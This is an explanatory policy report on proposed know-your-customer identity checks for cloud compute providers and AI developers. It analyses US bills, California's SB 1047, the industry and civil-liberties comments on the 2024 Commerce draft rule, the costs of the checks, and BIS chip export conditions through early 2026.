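Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try dividing a project among several accounts or providers, much as bank customers split their deposits to evade reports on cash transactions over $10,000, a practice called structuring. Dividing a project is harder than splitting cash, because training works best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips. Providers could also share information to detect a customer who splits its orders among them. Since antitrust law might restrict such cooperation between competitors, Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

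Customers could use shell companies to hide their real owners. Because so few customers would be above the threshold, government investigators could carry out spot checks themselves, but the authors still expected determined actors to try to disguise their identities.

Cloud companies also have difficulty finding out what customers are doing, because they promise privacy. Some offer "confidential computing," which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. Training a model and running one can both require a great deal of computing power, so the bill alone may not show which one a customer is doing. The authors hoped that the type of cluster, the connections between chips and the hours of use would provide enough clues without inspecting the customer's code.

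Egan and Heim also worried about enforcement, because providers would know much more about the technology than the officials supervising them. The Bank Secrecy Act was a discouraging precedent. Regulators failed to enforce its reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim recommended substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggested rewarding employees who report them.

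Two other limits are more fundamental. The scheme would miss some specialized models that need little computing power but already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. According to the paper, a threshold low enough to catch every such model would produce too much information to be useful. The paper also mostly excluded the use of finished models. The scheme would not detect a person who asked a hosted model for help with a pathogen, because that person would not rent a cluster, even though the paper cited biological weapons as one reason for the scheme.

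### Asking developers to check their users

Checks by model developers could reach that person, and experts in these years generally supported the idea. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society on what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that are trying to build AI as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks. Of the 92 specialists asked, 51 responded, and none disagreed with "KYC screening," one of only seven practices out of 50 that no one opposed.

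The researchers chose participants for their expertise and availability, so the results do not represent AI specialists in general. They also suspected that the abstract wording of the statements increased agreement. Participants could support "KYC screening", for example, without agreeing on whether it meant giving an email address or showing a passport. The survey concerned good practice, not legal duties, although the researchers hoped that practices with broad support would eventually become part of standards and laws.

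In a second survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) had 76 experts rate the effectiveness of 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models might take. About 70 percent agreed that KYC screening would effectively reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Fewer agreed that it would do so for disruption of critical sectors such as infrastructure (62 percent), harm to democratic processes (53 percent), and bias and discrimination (39 percent).

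This ranking makes sense because one dangerous user may be enough for a biological attack, while a model can give biased answers to any number of honest users, whoever they are. Even for weapons risks, though, KYC came only in the middle of the list, well behind the reporting of safety incidents, which 91 percent thought effective. Uuk and colleagues did not include KYC among their eight priority measures. The experts also rated each measure on the assumption that the law required it, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. Only about 8 percent of the experts came from industry.

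Neither result gives much detail on how a developer would do the checking. Shah and colleagues later compared AI developers with gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order. US guidance recommends that these companies screen each order for dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. An AI developer could similarly filter requests and ask for a government ID before granting access to a model with dangerous capabilities. The ID alone would not show that someone is a legitimate scientist, so the comparison implies checking qualifications too.

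### The senators' framework of April 2024

The first congressional proposal on this subject to cover frontier models as a class came from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. On April 16, 2024, they sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a short framework on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office said the framework would apply only to models more advanced than any that then existed, and invited comments until May 17.

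The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) was a proposal with no legal force, although AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals that includes the text, labels it "enacted." Under the framework, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would report large purchases and heavy use to an oversight body. They would also ensure that "customers are known and vetted, particularly with respect to foreign persons." The word "particularly" implies that they would vet Americans too.

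Under the framework, developers would need a license before releasing a frontier model, and the terms would depend on the model's risks. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might be available only to "vetted customers" or for limited public use. This possible license condition is the closest the framework comes to identity checks for using a model, but it doesn't specify who would vet customers or what they would have to prove.

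### S. 5616: standards for chip sellers and cloud companies

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which was based on the framework. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new Under Secretary. It went to the Senate commerce committee and lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

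Section 5(b) would give the Under Secretary a year from enactment to issue KYC standards for two kinds of company. The first is sellers of "covered integrated circuits," meaning chips and computers in four export control categories. The second is providers of infrastructure as a service, which the bill defines much as the 2021 order does, including the condition about software that is "not predefined." Both would have to follow the standards when dealing with foreign persons. At a minimum, the standards would require them to collect:

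- the customer's name
- the customer's IP address, if there is one
- the place where the customer will use the product
- information on beneficial ownership
- anything else that the Under Secretary and the head of BIS consider appropriate.

This list is shorter than the one in the Commerce draft and leaves more decisions to officials. The bill does not define beneficial ownership or set a percentage. It requires the Under Secretary to write standards for "collecting" these details but does not explicitly require anyone to check them. Because the list is only a minimum, the Under Secretary could add verification, and would have to for the standards to resemble those for banks.

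The standards would also have to cover how providers retain this information, though the bill sets no minimum or maximum period. They would have to include privacy protections for personal and proprietary information that customers provide, but the bill does not describe those protections. For example, it does not specify whether a provider could use the data for marketing or how well it would have to secure them.

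Another standard would cover "identifying and reporting on potential customers or transactions that could pose national security risks." The word "potential" suggests that a company would have to report a worrying inquiry even if no sale followed. The bill does not define a national security risk, set a reporting deadline or specify who would receive the reports, though presumably the new office would. It also does not give companies the protection from lawsuits that banks receive when they report a customer. A company unsure of its duty might report too much to avoid a penalty, or too little to avoid angering customers.

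Section 5(b) does not require companies to refuse any customer. A company could report a customer and complete the sale the next day, unless sanctions or export controls prohibited it.

Unlike the framework, the standards have no threshold for computing power. They would cover a Brazilian student renting a cheap server for a website as well as a foreign laboratory renting ten thousand chips. But the laboratory could avoid them by renting through a Delaware subsidiary, because the bill counts any company organized under US law as a US person, whoever owns it. The provider would then have no duty to ask about beneficial owners. The Commerce draft at least partly closed this gap by applying its checks to American companies with foreign beneficial owners.

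Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to report to the Under Secretary on how they were following the standards. Under section 9, a company that violated any part of the bill could be fined up to $1 million per day. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the requirements. A prison sentence of up to ten years would apply only to someone who knowingly deployed a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, so poor customer checks alone would not be a crime under the bill.

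### What S. 5616 would require of developers

The bill gives developers of frontier models a separate set of duties, which do not include identifying customers. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous behavior during development, protect the model weights from theft, and report to the Under Secretary on both. Before deploying a model, they would have to evaluate how much it increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and submit the results.

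The Under Secretary could then begin a review, which would have to finish within 90 days, and prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. The developer could ask for another review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer might offer to reduce the risks by selling access only to vetted customers, but the bill does not mention this option. The bill drops the framework's tiers of licenses and gives the Under Secretary the power to prohibit deployment, but no express power to attach conditions to it.

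These duties apply only to "covered" models, which meet three conditions. They were trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order of October 2023. They are either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber operations. And they are available to users in the United States.

The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold counts the total operations used in training, so a developer could not avoid the duties by training more slowly on fewer chips. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would reach it in about 116 days at full speed. Computation is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Smith had wanted to begin with a computation threshold and soon replace it with one based on capabilities. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of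 Commerce would recommend to Congress, at least every two years, any changes to the threshold based on the risks that models pose.

The customer checks would apply regardless of the threshold. Cloud companies would have to identify foreign customers even if those customers never trained a model. AI developers would not have to identify the people using their models, however powerful the models were.

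### California's checks on users of large clusters

California came closer to enacting such checks. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The public debate was mostly about developers' safety duties, but section 22604 dealt with companies that operate large computing clusters. In its analysis of the bill, a California State Assembly committee described the section's provisions as "know your customer" requirements.

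The section covers clusters that can train AI and perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The duties begin when a customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model. For a new model, this means more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. For fine-tuning an existing covered model, it means at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of over $10 million. The checks depend on the amount of computing, not its purpose, so a pharmaceutical company running an equally large simulation would also trigger them.

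The operator would need written procedures for obtaining the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If the customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator would have to validate the information and repeat the assessment each time. It would also log the IP address, date and time whenever the customer used or managed the service.

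The bill would treat American and foreign customers the same, so customers would gain nothing by falsely claiming to be American. But the section does not mention beneficial owners. A shell company could give its own name, a working telephone number and a plausible purpose without revealing who controlled it. The bill also lets operators avoid collecting personal data they would not otherwise hold, for example by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an employee's name. This protects employees' privacy but makes it harder to find the individuals behind a suspicious company.

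Operators would have to keep records of their checks for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. They would not have to report suspicious customers on their own initiative. They would need the ability to promptly shut down a customer's training or models, but section 22604 does not specify when they should use it.

A cluster operator could face a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a $10 million limit for related violations. The maximum for a first violation would be 0.05 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders, which might worry an operator more.

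The California Legislature's bill placed much heavier duties on developers, including a safety protocol, yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions, and any serious harm resulting from them, to the model. This tracing would not necessarily identify the user, and the bill did not explicitly require developers to find out who their users were. A developer might have chosen identity checks as one of the "appropriate safeguards" the bill required against serious harm.

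### The proposals against the four duties

The word "KYC" covers quite different combinations of duties in these texts:

| Proposal | Who would carry the duties | Verify | Record | Report | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | The company dealing directly with the customer, in cases such as sensitive uses | Yes | Yes, but by whom is unsettled | Possibly large training runs | Not specified |
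| Egan and Heim | Compute providers, for customers above a threshold | Yes, including owners | Yes | "High-risk" customers | Entity List members without a license |
| AGORA text of the senators' framework | Sellers and renters of large amounts of computing hardware | "Known and vetted" | Not specified | Large purchases and heavy use | Not specified |
| U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616 | Chip sellers and cloud companies, for foreign customers | Collect details; checking left to officials | Yes, for an unspecified period | Risky customers and transactions | No |
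| California Legislature bill, SB 1047 | Operators of large clusters, for all very large customers | Yes, but not owners | Seven years | Only on request | Ability to shut down, with no stated trigger |

None of them covers resellers in much detail. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate customers who sublet computing power. S. 5616 would probably treat an American reseller as a provider, because its definition includes anyone who makes infrastructure services available to customers. If a reseller in Portugal rented servers from an American company, however, the company would have to collect the reseller's details, but the bill's minimum standards would not require it to find out who the reseller's customers were.

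A foreign AI company could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rent enough chips in California to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the compute provider would identify the subsidiary's foreign owners and might have to report them. Under SB 1047, the provider would record the subsidiary's name and purpose but would not have to ask who owned it. Under S. 5616, the provider would not have to ask anything, because the subsidiary is a US person. If the foreign company instead opened an API account and collected millions of answers from an American model to train its own, neither bill would require the American developer to find out the company's identity.

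## From 2024: objections on privacy, cost and competitiveness

Commerce took comments on its draft cloud rule until April 29, 2024, and received nearly 500 (Friedman 2024, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). The main trade associations and civil-liberties groups accepted the aim of stopping foreign hackers but objected to the means. Most of their arguments also apply to later proposals, though some are stronger and others weaker when a company must identify the people using an AI model instead of the people renting its servers.

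### What the commenters asked for

i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the draft. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind it. NetChoice (2024), which represents online businesses, preferred voluntary identity checks and criteria aimed at high-risk foreign customers. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major cloud providers, asked Commerce to rely mainly on the abuse-deterrence programs that the draft offered as an exemption.

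BSA (2024), which represents software companies, asked for narrower changes. It wanted Commerce to expressly exclude finished software and development platforms, let customers use their accounts while checks continue, and drop the criminal penalties. BSA thought customer checks could play "an important role" in overseeing AI if they focused on the most capable models.

The largest cloud companies also objected. Amazon warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers and divert resources from more effective security work (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft, which had proposed customer checks for AI a year earlier, asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft's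 two positions are compatible because its proposal covered situations such as sensitive uses, while the Commerce draft covered every foreign cloud customer.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the goal but objected to reporting subscriber information. The Global Network Initiative, in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), questioned whether better security requires companies to collect and disclose personal data at all.

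The draft had supporters too. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called customer identification "an important and appropriate first step." They recommended that Commerce introduce it first and postpone the reports on AI training until allied countries adopted similar rules.

### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

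*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that a foreign hacker could avoid the draft's identity checks by claiming to be American, so Americans would have to prove their identity too. Because electronic IDs are not widely available, providers would have to examine documents by hand, remotely and in many languages.

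i2Coalition and CCIA based a legal argument on this. IEEPA gives the president power over transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. If a provider must collect an American's details before renting that American a server, they argued, Commerce is regulating a domestic sale and exceeding its authority. Commerce could reply that the draft requires only "reasonable due diligence" on people who claim to be American, and that finding out whether a rule applies to someone is different from applying it. That reply is more convincing if due diligence means looking at a billing address than if it means asking for a passport.

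i2Coalition proposed letting a provider treat customers as American if they signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or certified that they were American. Any one of these would be enough. This would spare nearly all Americans, but it would also exempt many of the hackers the rule was meant to catch. The coalition itself cited a presidential advisory committee's finding that most malicious actors route their activity through at least one intermediary. If the last intermediary is a server in Virginia, the hacker appears to have a US address.

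S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024, has the same problem because its minimum standards include no method for recognizing a foreign customer. California's SB 1047 avoided this by using a computing threshold instead of nationality.

A provider can apply thresholds of this kind without asking small customers anything, because it already knows how much each customer uses or spends. Voci asked Commerce to limit the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allies and major trading partners. An exemption based on nationality would require the provider to verify that a customer who claimed to be Canadian really was, which is hardly easier than verifying that someone is American.

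### Names and documents on file

A provider that verifies its customers accumulates personal data. The Global Network Initiative expected governments to demand this data and hackers to try to steal it. ITIF was especially worried about scans of identity documents, which could make cloud providers a target. CCIA added that foreign governments might demand the records of American providers and their resellers, or pass similar laws to identify dissidents, journalists and human rights workers.

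The risk depends partly on what the provider keeps. According to Commerce's summary in the Federal Register (2024), providers would have to record a description of any document used to verify a customer, which suggests they could check a passport, describe it in their records and delete the scan. But they would still have to keep the customer's name, address, payment details and IP address logs, which are what a government looking for a dissident would want. Deleting scans would therefore protect customers better against identity theft than against surveillance.

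BSA proposed keeping records for at most 90 days instead of two years. It argued that long retention makes providers more attractive targets and conflicts with the principle, in both US government guidance and European law, that organizations should keep no more personal data than they need. But investigations often start late. ITIF cited Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. If such a group had rented a server early on and then abandoned it, even a two-year rule might not preserve the records.

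Providers would have to give some of the data directly to the government by reporting foreign customers who train large AI models. BSA and the Global Network Initiative argued that this conflicts with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally prohibits providers from giving the government customer records without legal process. According to BSA, the government needs at least a subpoena for basic details such as a name or means of payment, a court order for other records and a warrant for the content of communications. The draft would require providers to send Commerce the basic details and information about the training run without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

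This is probably the strongest legal objection to the AI reports, because an agency can't use a regulation to override a statute. It is weaker against identity checks, since the provider would keep those records and investigators could request them through the usual process. BSA suggested making foreign customers report their own training to the government, so that the provider would only have to confirm that they had. Congress could also create an exception to the statute. A bill such as S. 5616, which would require companies to report risky customers, would be easier to defend legally if it expressly included one.

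### Anonymous speech

People rent servers to publish as well as to compute. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) described the draft as a threat to online free speech. i2Coalition was concerned about people under repressive governments who rely on file storage, forums and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic. Most of these people are foreign, so the identity checks would apply to them if Commerce counted such services as infrastructure.

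In its comment on Commerce's earlier advance notice, the International Center for Law & Economics said that US constitutional law has a long tradition of protecting anonymous speech, but that courts and police can't enforce the law against people they can't find.

Foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke the First Amendment, so the constitutional argument depends mostly on the Americans who would have to identify themselves. The argument gets stronger the more a provider asks of Americans to establish that they aren't foreign. Supporters could point out that, under the draft, a blogger could stay anonymous to readers even though the hosting company knew who she was. That would do little to protect a blogger who mainly fears the government, which could order the company to identify her.

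IEEPA also has its own protection for speech, which bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly," the movement of information or informational materials across borders. i2Coalition and CCIA argued that the draft would do this because Commerce wanted to include services that mainly transmit content, such as networks that store copies of web pages close to readers. The argument seems weaker for an ordinary rented server, where the customer is buying computing capacity.

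### What the checks would cost, and for whom

i2Coalition countered Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per account with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. These figures show what a full compliance program can cost, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a check at sign-up. In the same survey, nearly all the banks had at least 500 employees working on customer checks, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 checks a month. Even a bank with 500 such employees and 4,000 checks would complete only eight per employee per month. Its staff must be doing much more than comparing a name with a passport.

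Setting up the program is a separate expense. One i2Coalition member estimated that it would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and up to $1 million or more. Most sign-up systems collect only the information needed for billing, so the company would have to hire an identity-checking vendor, rebuild its sign-up process and create secure storage for the records. A $1 million expense would come to $1 per account for a provider with a million accounts and $100 per account for one with 10,000.

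CCIA expected providers to respond partly by withdrawing free services, such as protection against attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. Small businesses and civil society groups use these services, which earn providers no revenue to pay for identity checks.

In the Federal Register, Commerce considered and rejected an exemption for small providers, because attackers could use an unregulated one to reach the wider network. That is a reasonable objection to a complete exemption, but small providers could still have lighter duties. Voci proposed tiers based on a provider's size, complexity, products and risk. i2Coalition asked for a full exemption for mass-market services, meaning those designed and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. This would leave a large gap if hackers rent the same cheap servers as everyone else.

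Small companies could also share the work of running the abuse-deterrence programs that would earn an exemption from identity checks, a "consortium" approach that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) was studying. But several commenters doubted that companies would invest in these programs under the draft, alone or together, because Commerce set no deadline for deciding on an application and could revoke an exemption at any time. CCIA predicted that many would choose identity checks, even if they thought them less effective, because those requirements were more certain.

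### Customers who could go elsewhere

Commerce can regulate American providers but has no direct authority over their foreign competitors. A customer in Jakarta who doesn't want to submit ownership documents, or wait for an American company to review them, could rent from a foreign provider that asks only for a card number. BSA considered the wait alone a serious obstacle and asked Commerce to let customers start immediately. Amazon warned that some customers might move to less secure computers of their own, where no cloud company would watch for abuse.

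i2Coalition, BSA and NetChoice all predicted that customers would leave, but none estimated how many. Moving an established business from one cloud to another is difficult, so the effect would probably be greatest among new customers. The AI training reports might push away larger ones. ITIF pointed out that foreign developers regard their plans as trade secrets and don't want a cloud company telling the US government about them.

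Banks are less exposed to this problem because many countries impose similar duties on them. Voci argued that cloud computing has no equivalent international standards, and that foreign cloud providers generally don't verify identity. Feldgoise and Dohmen cited much the same facts but concluded that the United States should persuade its allies to adopt matching rules and begin its own identity checks in the meantime, accepting some loss of business. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other trade associations suggested that Commerce consider limiting the AI reports to countries of concern, which would avoid antagonizing friendly governments.

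European privacy law makes agreement harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and it treats some technical data, such as IP addresses, as personal. An American provider with customers in France could be required by the US to record when and from where a customer logged in, and then have to justify keeping that record under EU law. ITIF and the Chamber of Commerce also warned that the rule would give European governments, which already cited possible US access to data, another reason to favor their own cloud companies.

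Shorter retention periods and exemptions for allies would reduce the conflict. But exempting allies would make a German identity more valuable to a hacker, and a provider that didn't check that identity would be relying on the customer's word.

### When the customer only sends prompts

The commenters were writing about rented computers. If the duty applied instead to developers selling access to frontier models through an API, it would cover more customers, and the typical account would be smaller. A half-hour identity check is a minor inconvenience for someone renting thousands of chips to train a large model, but it may put off an API customer spending a few dollars on a weekend project. The objection to checking everyone is therefore stronger for a model API, unless the law sets a threshold.

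Privacy is also a greater concern with AI models than with cloud services. ITIF pointed out that cloud companies generally don't have access to their customers' content, whereas banks see the transactions they report. An AI developer is more like a bank, because its systems receive every prompt, and people ask models about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. A prompt attached to a verified name might show that a woman was asking how to leave her husband, while a server log might show only when and where she connected. The risk depends largely on whether the developer keeps prompts and whether it stores them separately from identity records.

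The same access weakens some objections. ITIF doubted that suspicious-use reports from cloud companies would be useful, but a developer's reports could be much more informative, and more intrusive. BSA wanted to exclude finished software, arguing that a product whose functions the seller has fixed in advance carries little risk of misuse. That may be true of payroll software, but a frontier model is also the seller's software and can help a customer write malicious code. Feldgoise and Dohmen observed that the harm from a large model depends largely on how people use it, and asked why the draft focused on training. They were discussing models running on rented servers, but their point also supports checks on people who use a developer's API.

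The free-speech argument probably gains the most. An API customer sends text and gets text back, which is more like reading or asking a librarian a question than renting a machine. IEEPA's protection for informational materials would also be easier to invoke if the product is written answers. A court might still see the model as a tool or a service. An identity check limited to dangerous capabilities would also be easier to defend than one covering every question.

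The cost depends on which companies must verify identities. Few companies develop frontier models, and they are better able to afford a compliance program than a small web host. Some, including OpenAI, already verify some of their customers. But if the law also covers businesses that build products on those models, small companies would again face the cost. A two-person company selling a homework assistant could have to identify thousands of students.

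Switching suppliers may also be easier, because a customer can send prompts to another company's model by changing a small part of its software and testing the results, without moving databases and websites. How many would switch depends on how good the foreign and freely downloadable models are.

### Checking a million accounts

To see how much difference a threshold could make, suppose a developer has one million API accounts, nearly all belonging to legitimate customers. It could check all of them or only the 2 percent (20,000) that spend the most. The $2 price of an automated check and the refusal rates are also assumptions. The other prices are Commerce's estimate for a cloud account and the range i2Coalition cited for bank reviews.

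| | All 1,000,000 accounts | Top 20,000 by spending |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check at $2 (assumption) | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Staff check at $39 (Commerce) | $39 million | $780,000 |
| Bank review at $500 (low figure) | $500 million | $10 million |
| Bank review at $4,500 (high figure) | $4.5 billion | $90 million |
| Legitimate accounts refused at a 1 percent error rate (assumption) | 10,000 | 200 |
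| Legitimate accounts refused at a 5 percent error rate (assumption) | 50,000 | 1,000 |

At 20 minutes each, checking every account would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people at 2,000 hours each. Checking only the top 2 percent would take fewer than four people.

The table leaves out the cost of setting up the program. If setup costs $1 million in both cases, automated checks cost a total of $3 million for everyone, or $1.04 million for only the top spenders. The threshold then saves about $2 million, which a large developer might hardly notice. Its main benefit would be that 980,000 customers don't have to hand over their documents and far fewer lose access by mistake. With staff checks, the totals are $40 million and $1.78 million, so the threshold saves much more.

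A threshold doesn't guarantee lower costs, however, because the biggest spenders are likely to be companies, whose beneficial owners the developer might also have to identify. If each of those 20,000 accounts needed a $500 review, the program would cost $11 million including setup, more than three times as much as an automated check of everyone.

The refusal figures count accounts, and an account may belong to one hobbyist or to a company with hundreds of employees who depend on the model. The 200 mistaken refusals among the top spenders could therefore affect thousands of people. Appeals would be cheap by comparison. If all 10,000 customers wrongly refused under the universal check appealed, and each appeal took 20 minutes of staff time at Commerce's rate, the developer would spend $390,000. If all 200 top spenders appealed, it would spend $7,800.

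Whether 2 percent is enough depends on whom the law is meant to catch. A rival laboratory collecting millions of answers through one account would probably be among the top spenders. Someone seeking help with a pathogen might need only a few dozen prompts and would probably be among the 980,000 accounts that the developer would not check. The law could reach that person by requiring a check before anyone uses a model's most dangerous capabilities, whatever they spend. If 20,000 customers asked for those capabilities, the costs and the number of mistaken refusals would be the same as in the table's right-hand column, but many of the people refused would be biologists and security researchers with legitimate reasons.

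## 2025 to early 2026: the cloud rule stalls and Congress turns to remote access

Commerce never put its cloud rule into effect. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, and the other is still in force, but no rule implements it. Over the next year, policymakers worried less about hackers renting servers and more about Chinese companies renting AI chips. Export law restricts the sale of those chips to China, but it is disputed whether the law also covers using them remotely from China.

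### A draft left pending

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was meant to carry out two executive orders. Trump's Order 13984 of 2021 called for the identity checks, and Biden's Order 14110 of 2023 called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office but left Order 13984 in place.

The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) is the clearest official evidence that the 2021 order still stands. The notice, dated March 24, 2026, extends the emergency over foreign hacking by a year, to April 2027. It lists both the 2021 order and Biden's order among the steps taken to deal with the emergency, and marks only Biden's as revoked. Commerce therefore still has instructions to write a rule on identity checks, though the deadline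 passed in July 2021.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposed rule or formally withdrawn it. In February 2026, a website that tracks federal rules listed no final version. Agencies sometimes leave proposals pending for years.

If Commerce revived the rule, it could still base the identity checks on the 2021 order. The requirement to report AI training would be harder to keep, because the order that called for it has been revoked and critics had already argued that it conflicts with the Stored Communications Act. Commerce might also need to ask for comments again, since the existing ones date from early 2024 and contain little about selling access to models.

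### Renting a chip is not exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over "items," meaning goods, software and technology. BIS can control their export from the United States, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer to a new user or use within a foreign country. In all three cases, an item moves or changes hands.

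When a company in Shenzhen rents a processor in Virginia, it sends in data and gets results back, but the processor stays in Virginia under its owner's control. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Crowell & Moring, CM Trade Law, 2026) explains that BIS did not consider providing cloud computing services to be an export. Cloud companies had relied on that view for nearly twenty years.

American chips in other countries create a similar problem. A seller might lawfully ship processors to a data center in Malaysia, whose owner then rents them to the company in Shenzhen. BIS can control the shipment and set conditions on it, but it has traditionally viewed the rental as only a service.

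Export rules do, however, restrict how Americans may support foreign weapons programs and military intelligence, even if they ship nothing. In May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement applying these restrictions to AI. An American cloud company might need a license if it knew a customer headquartered in China would use its machines to train a model for those purposes. A chip seller might need one if it knew a foreign cloud company would do such training for a Chinese customer.

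The statement did not cover ordinary commercial models or create a general duty to identify customers. A provider's liability depended on what it knew, which gives a careful provider a reason to investigate suspicious customers. But a provider that asks few questions may never learn enough to need a license. It could still be liable if the government can show that it deliberately avoided the facts.

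BIS also announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published that January. The rule would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips to most of the world, limited the quantities going to many countries, and controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The announcement came two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule.

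Formal repeal was slower. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it by mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to the government's regulatory agenda, BIS had intended to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework. Until it does, the existing rules remain in the regulations, and companies have only the agency's announcement that it will not enforce them.

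### Customer checks as a condition of selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can set conditions on the hardware it licenses without needing power over cloud services. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that took effect on January 15, made it easier to sell certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny license applications for these chips, but under the rule it would consider each one on its merits if the exporter met a list of conditions.

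Several conditions protect American buyers. For any chip model, the total processing power sold to China and Macau may be at most half of that sold for use in the United States. Under another condition, BIS wrote in the preamble, the "ultimate consignee," the buyer that finally receives the chips, must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access." A Chinese data center that buys H200s and rents them out must therefore know its customers well enough to keep prohibited ones off the machines.

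The binding text is less demanding. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. The text omits the word "rigorous" and doesn't specify which documents the buyer must check, whether the buyer must identify beneficial owners, or how long it must keep records. BIS can judge whether the procedures are good enough when it decides on the license.

The text is more specific about whom the procedures must keep out, including military and military-intelligence users, organizations on the Entity List, and anyone using the chips for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. An ordinary Chinese AI company may rent the chips. Unlike the 2024 draft, which was meant to distinguish foreigners from Americans, these checks are meant to separate some Chinese customers from others.

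The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers with ties to China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A customer belongs on the list if it is in one of these places or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For a data center in China, the list would probably include nearly every customer. A company with four large tenants could easily draw up the list, but a general cloud company with 100,000 customers could hardly do so, and its list would soon be out of date.

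BIS expected the policy to bring in 100 more license applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to find out who will be using a Chinese data center, though it might be enough to fill in a form.

One condition goes beyond rented hardware. If the buyer or a user of the chips provides infrastructure as a service, the exporter must verify that it will not give prohibited parties remote access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities." This would presumably include API access to such a model. A Chinese company that trained a chatbot on rented H200s might have to keep the Chinese military from using it. The buyer also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

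These conditions are hard to check from Washington. A Chinese buyer screens the customers, an American exporter passes on the buyer's assurances, and BIS tries to confirm them. The 2024 draft relied on a similar chain for foreign resellers, but an American cloud company can cut off a reseller's access to its servers, while an exporter that has delivered its chips can only refuse to sell more. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, which might require cooperation from companies or officials in China.

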